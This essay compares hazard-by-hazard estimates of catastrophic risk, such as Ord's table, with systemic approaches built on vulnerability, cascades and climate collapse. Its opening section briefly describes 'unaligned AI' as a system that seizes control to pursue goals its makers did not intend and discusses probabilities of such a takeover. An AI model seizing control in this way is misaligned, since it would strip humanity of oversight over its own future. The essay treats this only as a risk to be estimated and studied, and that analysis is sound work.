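# Hazard-by-hazard and systemic approaches to catastrophic risk

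## Estimating the risk of each hazard: from Bostrom's list to Ord's table

Researchers on global catastrophic risk study how likely humanity is to suffer a worldwide disaster and which precautions would do the most good. Some take a hazard-by-hazard approach. They estimate the probability of catastrophe from each possible cause, such as engineered pandemics or AI systems that escape human control, then rank the results and add them up. Others take a systemic approach. They think catastrophes come from the way dangerous events interact with weaknesses in society and with people's responses, so a list of causes is the wrong place to begin. The two groups disagree about how much of the danger a list of separate probabilities can capture.

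How many people a pandemic kills depends partly on how easily the germ spreads and what share of the infected it kills. But the same germ does more damage in a world with busy airports, because it reaches more people before anyone notices, and still more where hospitals have no spare beds. The germ is a *hazard*, an event or process that could directly set off a catastrophe. Air travel adds to *exposure*, the extent to which people or systems are within the hazard's reach. The lack of beds is a *vulnerability*, a property of a society that increases the damage from a given hazard.

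*Global catastrophic risk* is the risk of enormous loss of life and well-being worldwide, and researchers often set the threshold at the death of 10% of humanity. An *existential catastrophe* is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction, irreversible collapse or inescapable dystopia. A pandemic that killed a billion people would exceed the 10% threshold, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt.

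### The table

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up an influential early list of existential hazards in a 2002 paper. It included nuclear war, engineered germs, badly programmed superintelligence, asteroid impacts and runaway warming. Bostrom did not estimate the risk of each hazard, but he did estimate the total risk, which Aird's (2020) database of published estimates records as probably 25% or more.

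In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave his best estimate of the chance that each source of risk causes an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years.

| Source of risk | Chance in 100 years | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
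| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| All natural risks (asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |

Some of these rows are broad. According to Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, "other human-caused risks" includes dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. "Unaligned AI" mainly means a system that seizes control to pursue goals its makers did not intend, though Ord left it unclear how much else the entry covers.

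The estimates at the bottom of the table are based on data. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explained that astronomers think they have found all four near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across. The chance of one that size hitting Earth is about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century, and at most a hundredth of that in the next one, because none of the four is on course for Earth. For natural hazards as a group, he estimated the risk from how long *Homo sapiens* has survived, which is about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99^2000, or roughly 2 in a billion. The true rate must therefore be far lower, even counting natural hazards that nobody has discovered yet. The argument is weaker for pandemics, because people now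 live and travel so differently, and it doesn't apply to hazards that humans have only just invented.

Ord's 10% estimate for AI is the product of two judgments. He gave a 50% chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century, and a 20% chance that, if it does, it loses control of its future. In the book, he based the first figure on the general view of AI researchers, but the second has no comparable basis.

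Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his numbers were subjective and that his chapters would not compel a reader to accept them. He wrote in the book that each entry could easily be three times too high or too low. His total also depends on a forecast of how society will respond to these dangers. If people carried on mostly ignoring them, Ord would put the risk at 1 in 3. He halved that figure because he expected near misses and better arguments to make people take the dangers more seriously.

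### Adding up the entries

The nine entries sum to about 19%, a little more than Ord's 1 in 6. Plain addition would be right only if no two of these catastrophes could belong to the same future. If they are independent, the way to combine them is to multiply together the chances of escaping each one:

1 − (0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × …) ≈ 18%

The catastrophes might also overlap completely. If every other catastrophe on the list happened only in futures where the AI catastrophe happened too, perhaps because the same failure of international cooperation led to them all, the total would be just the AI entry, 10%. The same table therefore fits any total from 10% to 19%, depending on how much the catastrophes overlap. Ord's own total is close to what independence would give, and the entries are too heavily rounded to support a more precise conclusion.

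The size of the top entries matters more than the overlap. The first four rows make up 98% of the sum. If the AI estimate alone varies by Ord's factor of three in either direction, and the hazards are still treated as independent, the total ranges from about 12% to about 36%. Removing nuclear war, climate change and all the natural risks from the table would barely change the total.

There is a subtler problem with interactions. Suppose a war between great powers would push governments into deploying AI recklessly. That extra danger is not a further item to add at the bottom, because a correct figure for AI already averages over futures with the war and futures without it:

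P(AI catastrophe) = P(war) × P(AI catastrophe, given war) + P(no war) × P(AI catastrophe, given no war)

The total of a hazard list can therefore include interactions between hazards, if the estimator considered them when setting each entry. But nobody can separate out their effect from the entries alone. A reader who knows only that the estimate is 10% can't tell whether war doubles the danger or makes no difference, and someone deciding whether to spend a career on preventing war needs to know which.

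### Risk factors

Ord saw this, and his scheme has a second part that people who quote the table often skip. An *existential risk factor* is something that raises the chance of existential catastrophe by making other risks worse. To measure its importance, Ord asks how far total existential risk would fall if the factor disappeared:

contribution of a factor = total risk as things stand − total risk with the factor removed

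His main example is war between great powers, including the threat of it. Ord guessed that without it, total existential risk this century would be about a tenth lower, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. A tenth of 1 in 6 is 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points, which is more than 150 times his entry for all natural risks. If, for illustration, the chance of such a war were one in three, total risk would be 15% in a century without the war and 20% in a century with it, giving a weighted average of 1 in 6.

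A factor's contribution is measured in the same units as a hazard's, so the two can be compared directly. But the contributions of different factors don't add up to the total risk, because they overlap. Once one factor is removed, removing another may reduce the risk by less.

Ord worried that this might lead people to drift from neglected, specific dangers into general good works, since almost anything worthwhile, such as better schools, could count as lowering existential risk by some route. He was also sceptical of what he called "double catastrophes". If two events are independent and each has a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000, so a scenario that needs both starts with a very low probability. He granted that correlation would change this, and said he would like to see others build the scariest cases they could.

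On Ord's figures, a slight increase in the largest risks adds far more to the total than a dramatic increase in small ones. In the interview he tried out a 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change that makes some other risk ten times worse. Applied to natural pandemics, that adds less than 0.005 percentage points, because the original risk is so small. But Ord also suggested that quite ordinary climate change might strain international relations enough to raise the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth. That would add about 1.3 points, slightly above the top of the range he guessed for climate change as a risk factor (0.1 to 1 point) and well above its direct entry in the table. He offered no method for estimating such pressures beyond asking what the world would be like without them. Critics such as Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, object that the field has strayed from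 best practice in disaster research.

Ord revisited his table in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, which covered about five years of change. He judged that the risk from climate change had gone down, since emissions were no longer heading for the worst scenario and scientists had narrowed the plausible range of warming. He thought nuclear risk had gone up because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last big arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the field's funding had pulled out. He considered the picture mixed for pandemics, where public institutions were weak but vaccines had arrived within a year. He also considered it mixed for AI, because the race between large companies had worsened while governments had become much more interested.

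Ord published no new numbers. He said that the old ones were mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten and that none of the risks had changed by that much. This is a fair answer, but it is awkward for the method because a global pandemic, a major war in Europe and the arrival of ChatGPT did not change a single entry. It is hard to say what news, short of catastrophe, would count against the table.

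### Testing the numbers

Aird found Ord's factor of three surprisingly confident. A commenter on Aird's post suggested that it may have come from the halfway point between one power of ten and the next on a logarithmic scale, which is a factor of about 3.2. The caveat therefore amounts to a claim that each entry is right to the nearest power of ten. That may be reasonable for asteroids, but it's a strong claim to make about AI or engineered germs.

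Other people's estimates vary by much more. In Aird's database, the median answer at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk was a 19% chance of extinction by 2100, which seems to support Ord's total, with 5% for superintelligent AI and 1% for nuclear wars. James Fodor, replying to *The Precipice* in 2020, put the AI risk at 0.05% and the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%, about 200 and 17,000 times lower than Ord's entries. The comparison isn't exact, because Fodor considered only one route to an AI catastrophe and counted only extinction for pandemics, and he asked readers not to take his figures very seriously. Aird also warns that many of the people in the database had read or talked to each other, so where they agree, they may be repeating one another.

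In a 2020 paper in the journal *Futures*, Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox collected quantified claims about existential hazards and compared the methods behind them. The methods included abstract arguments from how long humanity has existed, extrapolation from smaller disasters, models of the steps leading to a disaster, surveys of experts and one person's considered opinion. They judged each method on its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, how easily a researcher with little money could use it, and its usefulness for policy. No method was best for every purpose. They criticised people in the field for continuing to cite figures from poor applications of a method when better ones were available. Ord's AI entry is a considered opinion split into two steps, which is easy to produce and explain but very weakly constrained by evidence.

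The most ambitious attempt to produce better estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters (people with a strong record on short-range questions) and 80 experts, most of them specialists in particular hazards. Participants forecast alone and then debated in teams, and the organisers paid them for persuasive reasoning and for predicting what others would say. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction from any cause. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 1%. Neither group's forecasts changed much over the months of debate. All four figures are well below Ord's, partly because he estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, which need not kill everyone.

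In 2025 the Institute scored the forecasts whose deadlines had passed. The two groups had been about equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would by then reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to the level of long-run risk they had forecast. The exercise therefore can't settle who is right about extinction, but it weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' lower figures because of their track record.

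### Does ranking inflate the top entry?

In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (June 2026), the pseudonymous blogger titotal raised a different objection, which concerns the act of ranking and would apply even to an unbiased estimator. When someone estimates many uncertain quantities and picks out the largest estimate, it tends to be one that is too high. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. A similar effect occurs at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

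In the post's model, an imaginary researcher estimates the probabilities of 100 threats. The true probabilities follow a power law, so small ones are more common than large ones, with a floor of 1 in 10 million. Each estimate is the true value multiplied by a random error, typically of up to a factor of 100 either way. The researcher then picks the threat with the highest estimate. In one run, the researcher gave the top threat a 6.64% chance of wiping out humanity when the true chance was 0.00002%. Over thousands of runs, the median overestimate of the top threat was a factor of about 60,000.

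Most of that number follows from the size of the errors. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is usually about two and a half standard deviations above the average. If the standard deviation is two orders of magnitude, that is an overestimate by a factor of 100,000. With only 10 threats, the median overestimate falls to a factor of around 1,000. Ord's table has about ten, but titotal argues that threats people considered and dismissed also count.

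The model's assumption about how dangerous the true threats can be also matters. Under its power law and floor, the chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1% is about 1 in 1,000, so the model nearly excludes an entry like Ord's for AI before anyone starts estimating. If the floor were raised to 1 in 1,000, no overestimate could exceed a factor of 1,000, because the model caps estimates at 100%. But many of the 100 estimates would then be at or near 100%, unlike those in published lists.

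Commenters raised the same points. dan.pandori said the choice of parameters fully explained the result, because the range of true threats was too narrow and the range of errors too wide. When titotal reran the model with both assumptions softened, the median overestimate was still more than 100 times. Jack_S objected that the imaginary researcher never learns anything. Real estimates of AI risk respond to arguments and to evidence about actual systems, and several people came to worry about AI independently, often before anyone had ranked any risks. The post's answer to this kind of objection is that the field is small and close-knit, so an early overestimate could have spread. That may be so, but it is a claim about history that the simulation can't support.

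In MaxReith's basic model, the highest estimate is badly inflated, but picking the threat with that estimate is still the best choice for someone who has to act on the ranking, because the researcher has no better way to choose. This changes when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In a variant with 50 well-grounded threats and 50 speculative ones, the top speculative threat appeared 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, when it was actually about a quarter as dangerous. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war and is based on much thinner evidence.

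The direction of the argument is sound, so someone who ranks very uncertain dangers should shrink the top figures. How much to shrink them depends on what range of true risks seemed plausible beforehand, and there is no data to settle that range. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would yield a tiny probability, but that figure would describe present systems, while the worry is about future ones.

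### Why give numbers at all?

Governments and donors have to divide money between pandemics, AI and nuclear weapons even if nobody estimates the probabilities, and their choice implies some view of which danger is larger. Comparing dangers by probability assumes that existential catastrophes are about equally bad, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Total existential risk* explains. Under that assumption, a rough figure gives readers information that words do not. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that it would have been almost irresponsible to write a whole book on these risks and call them only "serious" or "severe", because a reader could not tell whether he meant one in a million or something far higher.

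A stated number is also easier to criticise. Fodor could say that Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics was wrong by a factor of thousands, and show which steps he disagreed with, only because Ord had given a specific figure of 1 in 30. Aird worried that readers would anchor on the table but still thought it was good that Ord published it. Aird wrote that people concerned with the long-term future had already made many strategic decisions without first collecting and criticising estimates like these.

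## The case for studying vulnerabilities, 2018 to 2021

An asteroid impact and a nuclear war could kill most people in the same way, by filling the upper atmosphere with dust or soot that dims the sun for years and ruins harvests everywhere. Someone who lists them as separate hazards and ranks them by probability has no particular reason to notice this. From about 2018, several researchers argued that the field should pay more attention to such shared weaknesses and to how disasters spread.

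In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) call this work the third wave. The first began in the early 2000s, when Bostrom and others founded the field, hoping that technology would carry humanity beyond its biological limits. The second grew after 2009 with effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good, and its interest in the very long-run future. The third drew in people from ecology, disaster studies and public policy, who mostly cared less about the ethics of the far future. Many researchers have worked in more than one wave, the older kinds of work continue, and Beard and Torres don't present the waves as rival schools.

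### One food programme for three hazards

Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, divided every global catastrophe into three parts:

- a critical system, meaning something humanity needs to survive in its current form, which a threat pushes past a safe limit
- a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world
- a failure by people to prevent the threat or limit the damage.

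People lack the technology to deflect a large asteroid, so they could not prevent an impact. The impact would throw up dust that spreads around the globe and blocks sunlight for so long that the food system breaks down. A regional crop failure also damages the food system, but without some way to spread, it falls far short of a global catastrophe.

The critical systems range from physical conditions, such as a tolerable temperature, to food supply, health care and utilities. Failures can spread through wind and ocean currents, through human networks such as air travel, or through things that copy themselves, including viruses and computer worms. The human failures range from one person's biased judgement to poor coordination between governments.

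Avin and colleagues then placed eight scenarios on a grid of critical systems and spread mechanisms. They left human failures off the grid because including them would have split each scenario into many smaller ones. A pandemic that began because governments neglected veterinary surveillance therefore occupies the same squares as one that began with a laboratory escape, although the two call for different policies. This omission is serious because human failures are the part that governments can most directly correct.

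Even so, the grid makes some overlaps obvious. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars could all block sunlight and cause mass starvation. A programme to produce food without sunlight might protect people against all three, so Avin and colleagues suggested it could deserve more attention than previously thought. They cautioned that a measure relevant to several risks is not automatically a priority, because probability, effectiveness and cost matter too.

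A shared weakness can change priorities. For illustration, suppose each of the three hazards causes civilisation to collapse 20% of the time.

| Hazard (invented figures) | Chance per century | Chance of collapse if it happens | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 5% | 20% | 1.00% |
| Super-eruption | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| Asteroid impact | 0.1% | 20% | 0.02% |
| **Total** | | | **about 1.22%** |

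A food programme that halved the chance of collapse after any of these events would remove 0.61 percentage points of risk, while halving the chance of nuclear war would remove 0.5. A planner who worked down the list would probably start with war and might never consider the food programme, because it doesn't belong to any one row.

The food programme's advantage is small here because nuclear war accounts for most of the total risk. If the three hazards were equally likely, the programme would remove three times as much risk as halving the chance of any one of them. Large errors in the hazards' probabilities would not reverse the comparison, because halving the chance of collapse always removes half the total risk, and halving the chance of a single hazard can never remove more than that.

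But the calculation still uses hazard probabilities. Without them, nobody could tell whether the total was 1% or 0.001%, so nobody could judge whether the programme was worth its cost or should come before work on engineered pandemics. The example also assumes that both halvings are equally feasible and equally expensive. If the food programme could cut the chance of collapse by only a third, it would remove about 0.41 points, and preventing war would be the better choice. Preventing war would also save the people the bombs would have killed directly.

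### Weaknesses and defences

The legal scholars Liu, Lauta and Maas, in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (first published in 2018), borrowed a formula from disaster studies:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

If any of the three terms is zero, so is the risk. Liu and colleagues also sorted vulnerabilities by how people come to have them. Some are part of being human, such as the constant need for food. Others exist because nobody has acted, such as the lack of an asteroid defence programme. Some are by-products of what people have built, such as centralised power grids that a solar flare could knock out. A few are deliberate, such as the United States' policy of keeping nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack. Its warning systems can be wrong, but it values readiness and deterrence more than the extra safety of taking the missiles off alert. Laws can change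 how a country builds its grid or controls its missiles, though they can't remove the need for food.

Liu and colleagues feared that a neat technical fix for a famous hazard would give governments an excuse to avoid slower, costlier reforms. They wanted more attention for "boring apocalypses", in which societies decline through many interacting failures without any spectacular event. They also conceded that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter for a few overwhelming hazards, such as a physics experiment that made this region of space uninhabitable. This exception could be large, because anyone who expects a superintelligent AI to outmanoeuvre every human defence would include it, and AI is the largest entry in Ord's table.

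Vulnerability and exposure have no agreed units, so the formula is better for sorting problems than for calculating anything. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), proposed one in which every term is a probability:

p = c × g × e

Here *p* is the chance that a given risk causes human extinction. It is the product of *c*, the chance that prevention fails and a catastrophe begins; *g*, the chance that the response then fails and the catastrophe becomes global; and *e*, the chance that resilience fails too and nobody survives in the long run.

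Halving any one of the three factors halves the risk of extinction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *c* is 10%, *g* is 50% and *e* is 2%, so that *p* is 0.1%. Taking one percentage point off *e* would halve the risk, while taking one point off *c* would lower it by only a tenth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advised people to ask which factor they could halve the most times with the money they have. A factor close to 100% is usually a poor target. Once a large asteroid has hit, for example, little can keep the damage local, so money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food instead. Where all three defences have a decent chance of working, the cheap improvements to each soon run out, so a large budget is best spread across all three.

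The three factors are interchangeable only if extinction is all that counts. Halving *c* also halves the number of catastrophes that humanity survives, whereas halving *e* does not save the people who die in them. Anyone who also cares about these lesser catastrophes has an extra reason to favour prevention.

A catastrophe can also weaken the defences against the next one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues gave the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had sent extra traffic there, and the congestion stopped staff from keeping taxiing planes off the take-off route. Similarly, a global catastrophe and a second disaster soon after it could together cause an extinction that neither would have caused alone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledged that their formula leaves out such interactions and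 doesn't cover how to divide money between different risks.

### Fragile and vulnerable worlds

Some of the danger may come from technologies that look harmless, which is an unusual idea. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if anybody could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

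Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, governments can't reliably stop every small group from doing harm, the world has no dependable way to solve global problems together, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global economic output of more than 50% lasting over a decade. He left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

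Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), argued that white and grey balls could be enough. As technologies build on one another, more things depend on more other things. If a system needs every one of its *N* parts, and each part fails independently with probability *F*, then the chance that the whole system fails is:

1 − (1 − F)^N

If a system has 100 parts, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 63%. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and draught animals, and it could borrow from its neighbours if something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips and remote servers, and many other farms depend on the same ones. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers found that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which had shut down.

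Manheim hypothesised that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. For this to happen, at least one critical system must keep giving up resilience to gain efficiency, and some of its weak points must be hard to find. People must also be unable to return to simpler technology, perhaps because they have scrapped the old equipment and the workers who understood it have retired. Finally, failures must trigger one another or share a cause.

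A company can lose no more than its own existence, so it has an economic incentive to spend less on resilience than would be best for everyone who depends on it. Moderate spending could even make matters worse if it makes failures rare but still possible, because people will build much more on top of a weak system before it fails.

Complexity can plausibly create fragility, but the claim that it inevitably does is much weaker. A shortage of metallic paint is far less severe than the collapse of civilisation. Manheim also grants that computer networks handle failures well because engineers designed them to, which suggests that societies could choose to make other systems sturdier. The hypothesis has no timetable, so the absence of a collapse so far is weak evidence for or against it.

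The two hypotheses lead to different remedies. Bostrom thought a general defence against black balls would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance. Policing does nothing about fragility, because a fragile system can fail without anyone intending harm. Manheim accepted that global governance and limits on technology could help, but put more weight on funding technologies that make systems resilient.

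### Is a hazard the wrong place to start?

In 2021, Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* turned these ideas into a general criticism of the field's methods. Cremer and Kemp objected that the field's best-known texts equate risk with hazard. Climate scientists and disaster researchers also assess vulnerability, exposure and the risks created by people's responses, and they study cascades, in which the failure of one system causes others to fail. Adding up the direct effects of several hazards and asking whether they would kill everyone misses most of this.

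One of their examples is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The spraying doesn't look like a global catastrophe in itself, but if a nuclear war or some other disaster stopped it for a long time, the warming it had been preventing would happen very quickly. The danger would depend on how much warming that was and what state the world was in. Someone estimating the risk from nuclear war could include this effect, but a list of things that might kill everyone gives them little reason to look for it.

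Cremer and Kemp also objected to Ord's distinction between direct risks and risk factors. They thought nobody understands societies or the Earth system well enough to make it. Ord treats AI as a direct risk, although he called the case for it the most speculative of any major risk in his book. Researchers have far more data on climate change, yet some had concluded that it wasn't an existential risk.

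Cremer and Kemp's explanation is that the field favours hazards with a complete story about how everyone dies. A speculative technology can supply one because nobody can yet rule out the steps, whereas a well-studied danger has to fit the evidence. They warned that researchers who search for one hazard that kills everyone "will end up writing science fiction". (They wrote this about a year before the release of ChatGPT, when the AI systems in question were much further off.)

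The philosopher and lawyer Karin Kuhlemann had made a related complaint, which Beard and Torres summarise. She distinguished "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to one academic discipline, from "unsexy" ones such as soil erosion and freshwater shortages, which build up slowly and cross many disciplines. Her distinction gives good reason to suspect that research attention is skewed, but it doesn't show that the neglected risks are larger, since "sexy" risks can also be real.

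*Democratising Risk* proposes asking how much an event or process raises the overall chance of extinction, given the present state of the world, and by what plausible routes, instead of asking whether it is an existential risk. This is close to Ord's measure of a risk factor, which compares total risk with and without the factor. The main difference is that Cremer and Kemp would ask their question about everything, while Ord gives priority to direct risks. Their question is at least as hard to answer with a number as his, and they were sceptical of his numbers. They did not carry out a full assessment of this kind, though Kemp later worked on one for climate change. In 2025, *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, by Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, brought together much of the systemic work.

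Much of the paper is about values and politics. Cremer and Kemp said that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. By this they meant the combined beliefs that humans should move beyond their biology, that the best future contains as much well-being as possible, and that the distant future matters overwhelmingly. They argued that few people share this outlook, and that it could help governments justify mass surveillance or emergency powers. They wanted citizens' assemblies to judge the field's policy proposals.

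They said explicitly that research on hazards should continue. They wanted researchers to work across hazards as part of a fuller assessment, and to rely less on speculation where possible.

### Replies

Cremer also wrote a forum post about *Democratising Risk*, in which she said some senior scholars had tried to prevent the paper's publication because they feared offending funders. Several funders replied that such criticism wouldn't count against anyone, and some offered to pay for more of it. Other readers objected to the paper itself. A commenter called Rubi thought it tried to cover too much and often said there was a case against the dominant approach without making that case. Rubi was particularly annoyed that Cremer and Kemp called it unclear why speeding up safe technologies and slowing down dangerous ones would work better than outright bans, when defenders of that policy had already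 given reasons.

The criticism of the field's values may also matter less for its priorities, because people with many different worldviews can agree on much of what to prioritise. Someone who cares only about people alive today still has good reason to prevent an engineered pandemic, and *Democratising Risk* accepts that a wide range of moral theories condemn extinction. Values make more difference when a catastrophe would kill billions but leave survivors who could rebuild. On Bostrom's early view, such a disaster matters relatively little in the long run, while most people would consider it among the worst things imaginable.

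A practical objection to systemic accounts is that they seldom set priorities for funding. Avin and colleagues' grid shows where dangers overlap, but not how large they are. Manheim did not say which failures matter most. Better government would presumably help against nearly every danger, but it is very hard to estimate how much risk a given sum spent on it would remove. Ord's worry about drifting into general good works applies here too.

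Even measures that help against several hazards can undermine one another. *No Place to Hide?* examined which regions could best withstand seven kinds of catastrophe, including nuclear war, pandemics and large cyberattacks. It found several advantages that recur across them, including geographic isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralised systems, but many of these conflict, and some help with the immediate impact of a disaster at the expense of the recovery. No place is resilient against every hazard. Australia did well across the widest range of scenarios, but it would still need international trade and cooperation.

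*Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, offers a better argument for spending on general resilience when the worst hazards are ones that nobody has seen before. It says it is unclear whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could wipe out humanity. But it argues that a civilisation which avoids these disasters, or handles them well, would be much better placed to face a threat that could, because it would have more resources and more practice in foresight and coordination. This gives someone worried mainly about extinction a reason to care about smaller catastrophes, but not a way to decide how much of their budget to shift towards them.

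## Climate change, collapse and cascading crises, 2022 to 2025

The two approaches disagree most plainly about climate change. A hazard-by-hazard assessment will rank it low, because it is unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe directly. Ord put the chance of that at only 1 in 1,000 within a century, and it is hard to see how heat alone could kill everyone. But a hotter world could also have worse harvests, more refugees and more disputes between nuclear powers, any of which could make another disaster more likely or harder to survive. A systemic assessment counts these effects, so it may rank climate change near the top.

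### Climate Endgame

In August 2022, Kemp, Xu and colleagues asked in a perspective article, *Climate Endgame*, whether climate change could lead to worldwide collapse or even human extinction. They complained that hardly anyone had studied the question and argued for a programme of research, but gave no probability of collapse.

Kemp and colleagues expected mass deaths to come mainly from famine, extreme weather, conflict and diseases carried by insects and other animals. They cited an estimate that the chance of the four main maize-growing regions losing more than 10% of production in a given year rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. These threats can make one another worse. A cyclone that destroys the power grid leaves people without cooling in the next heatwave, and governments that ban food exports to protect their own citizens can create shortages elsewhere. They therefore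 counted people's responses as a fourth component of risk, alongside hazard, vulnerability and exposure.

Kemp and colleagues report that places with an average annual temperature above 29°C cover 0.8% of the world's land today, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast, and have about 30 million inhabitants. In a scenario with fairly high emissions and fast population growth, about 2 billion people would live in such places by 2070. Many of these places are in countries that already rank as unstable on the Fragile States Index. Kemp and colleagues also mapped the capitals of nuclear-armed states and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs, to suggest how heat, political breakdown and other hazards might coincide.

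An overlap on a map identifies places to study, but it doesn't measure how likely the chain of events is. The 2 billion figure counts people exposed to extreme heat and is not a forecast of deaths. How they would fare depends heavily on whether they can afford cooling and imported food. Kemp and colleagues called the index a rough proxy because it measures how fragile states are now rather than in 2070.

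Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had neglected high warming, citing text-mining studies of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The reports covered warming of at least 3°C less than its likelihood warranted, and their coverage had shifted over time towards 2°C and below. In a separate review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189 had a dedicated discussion of extreme health effects or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict. Kemp and colleagues attributed the focus on lower warming to the Paris Agreement's targets, scientists' fear of sounding alarmist, and the difficulty of studying high warming.

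Their agenda has four parts: the long-term behaviour of a much hotter planet, the routes to mass death, the fragility of societies, and an "integrated catastrophe assessment" that would combine all of this with other global dangers. For the assessment, they suggested running standard disaster scenarios through complex models of the kind economists built to understand the 2007–2008 financial crisis, to see which regions would run short of essentials. They hoped for rough probabilities at best. They also asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change.

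### The quarrel over extreme scenarios

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that catastrophes deserve study but denied that scientists were neglecting them. The two versions of the highest-emission scenario made up about half of all scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts, even though many experts had come to consider them implausible. The heat map's scenario assumed continued heavy reliance on coal in 2100 and no climate policy.

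They wrote that a more plausible high-end scenario would bring 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100 and cost roughly 2 to 15% of global economic output. Even on pessimistic assumptions about growth, output per person would more than double in most countries. They also thought exaggeration did harm. Predictions in the 1960s and 1970s of disastrous overpopulation had contributed to forced sterilisations and to China's one-child policy. In a recent international survey, 45% of young people said thoughts about climate change were damaging their daily lives.

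Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answered that counting high-emission scenarios does not measure how much research there is on catastrophe. A researcher can use the highest scenario to project wheat yields without considering what happens if exporters close their borders. The climate scientist Nigel Arnell held a similar view in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to perspective piece* (2022). He thought there were more high-emission studies than Kemp and colleagues recognised, but that they tended to cover direct impacts and leave out cascades. Both sides were therefore largely right about the literature they had in mind. The economic projections have the same gap. A model that leaves out wars and financial panics provides no evidence about whether warming would cause them.

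The reply also contained a small calculation that became a dispute of its own. Kemp and colleagues said that disaster could arise at any of five layers: human emissions, the Earth's response to them, the resulting impacts, the fragility of societies, and people's reactions. If each layer independently had a 99% chance of turning out without catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe somewhere would be:

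1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

Kemp and colleagues correctly calculated the chance that at least one of five layers goes wrong, given a 1% risk for each. Pielke (2022), in *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, called this a simple mistake and said they should have multiplied the five risks together. The result, 1 in 10 billion, is the chance that all five layers go wrong at once.

The main disagreement is about how many failures it takes to cause a catastrophe. Unexpectedly high emissions kill people only if the impacts are severe and societies cope badly, so one failure may well not be enough. If it took two, the same assumptions would give a risk of about 0.1%. The 5% is not an estimate, because the 99% was only an illustration and, as Kemp and colleagues pointed out, the layers influence one another.

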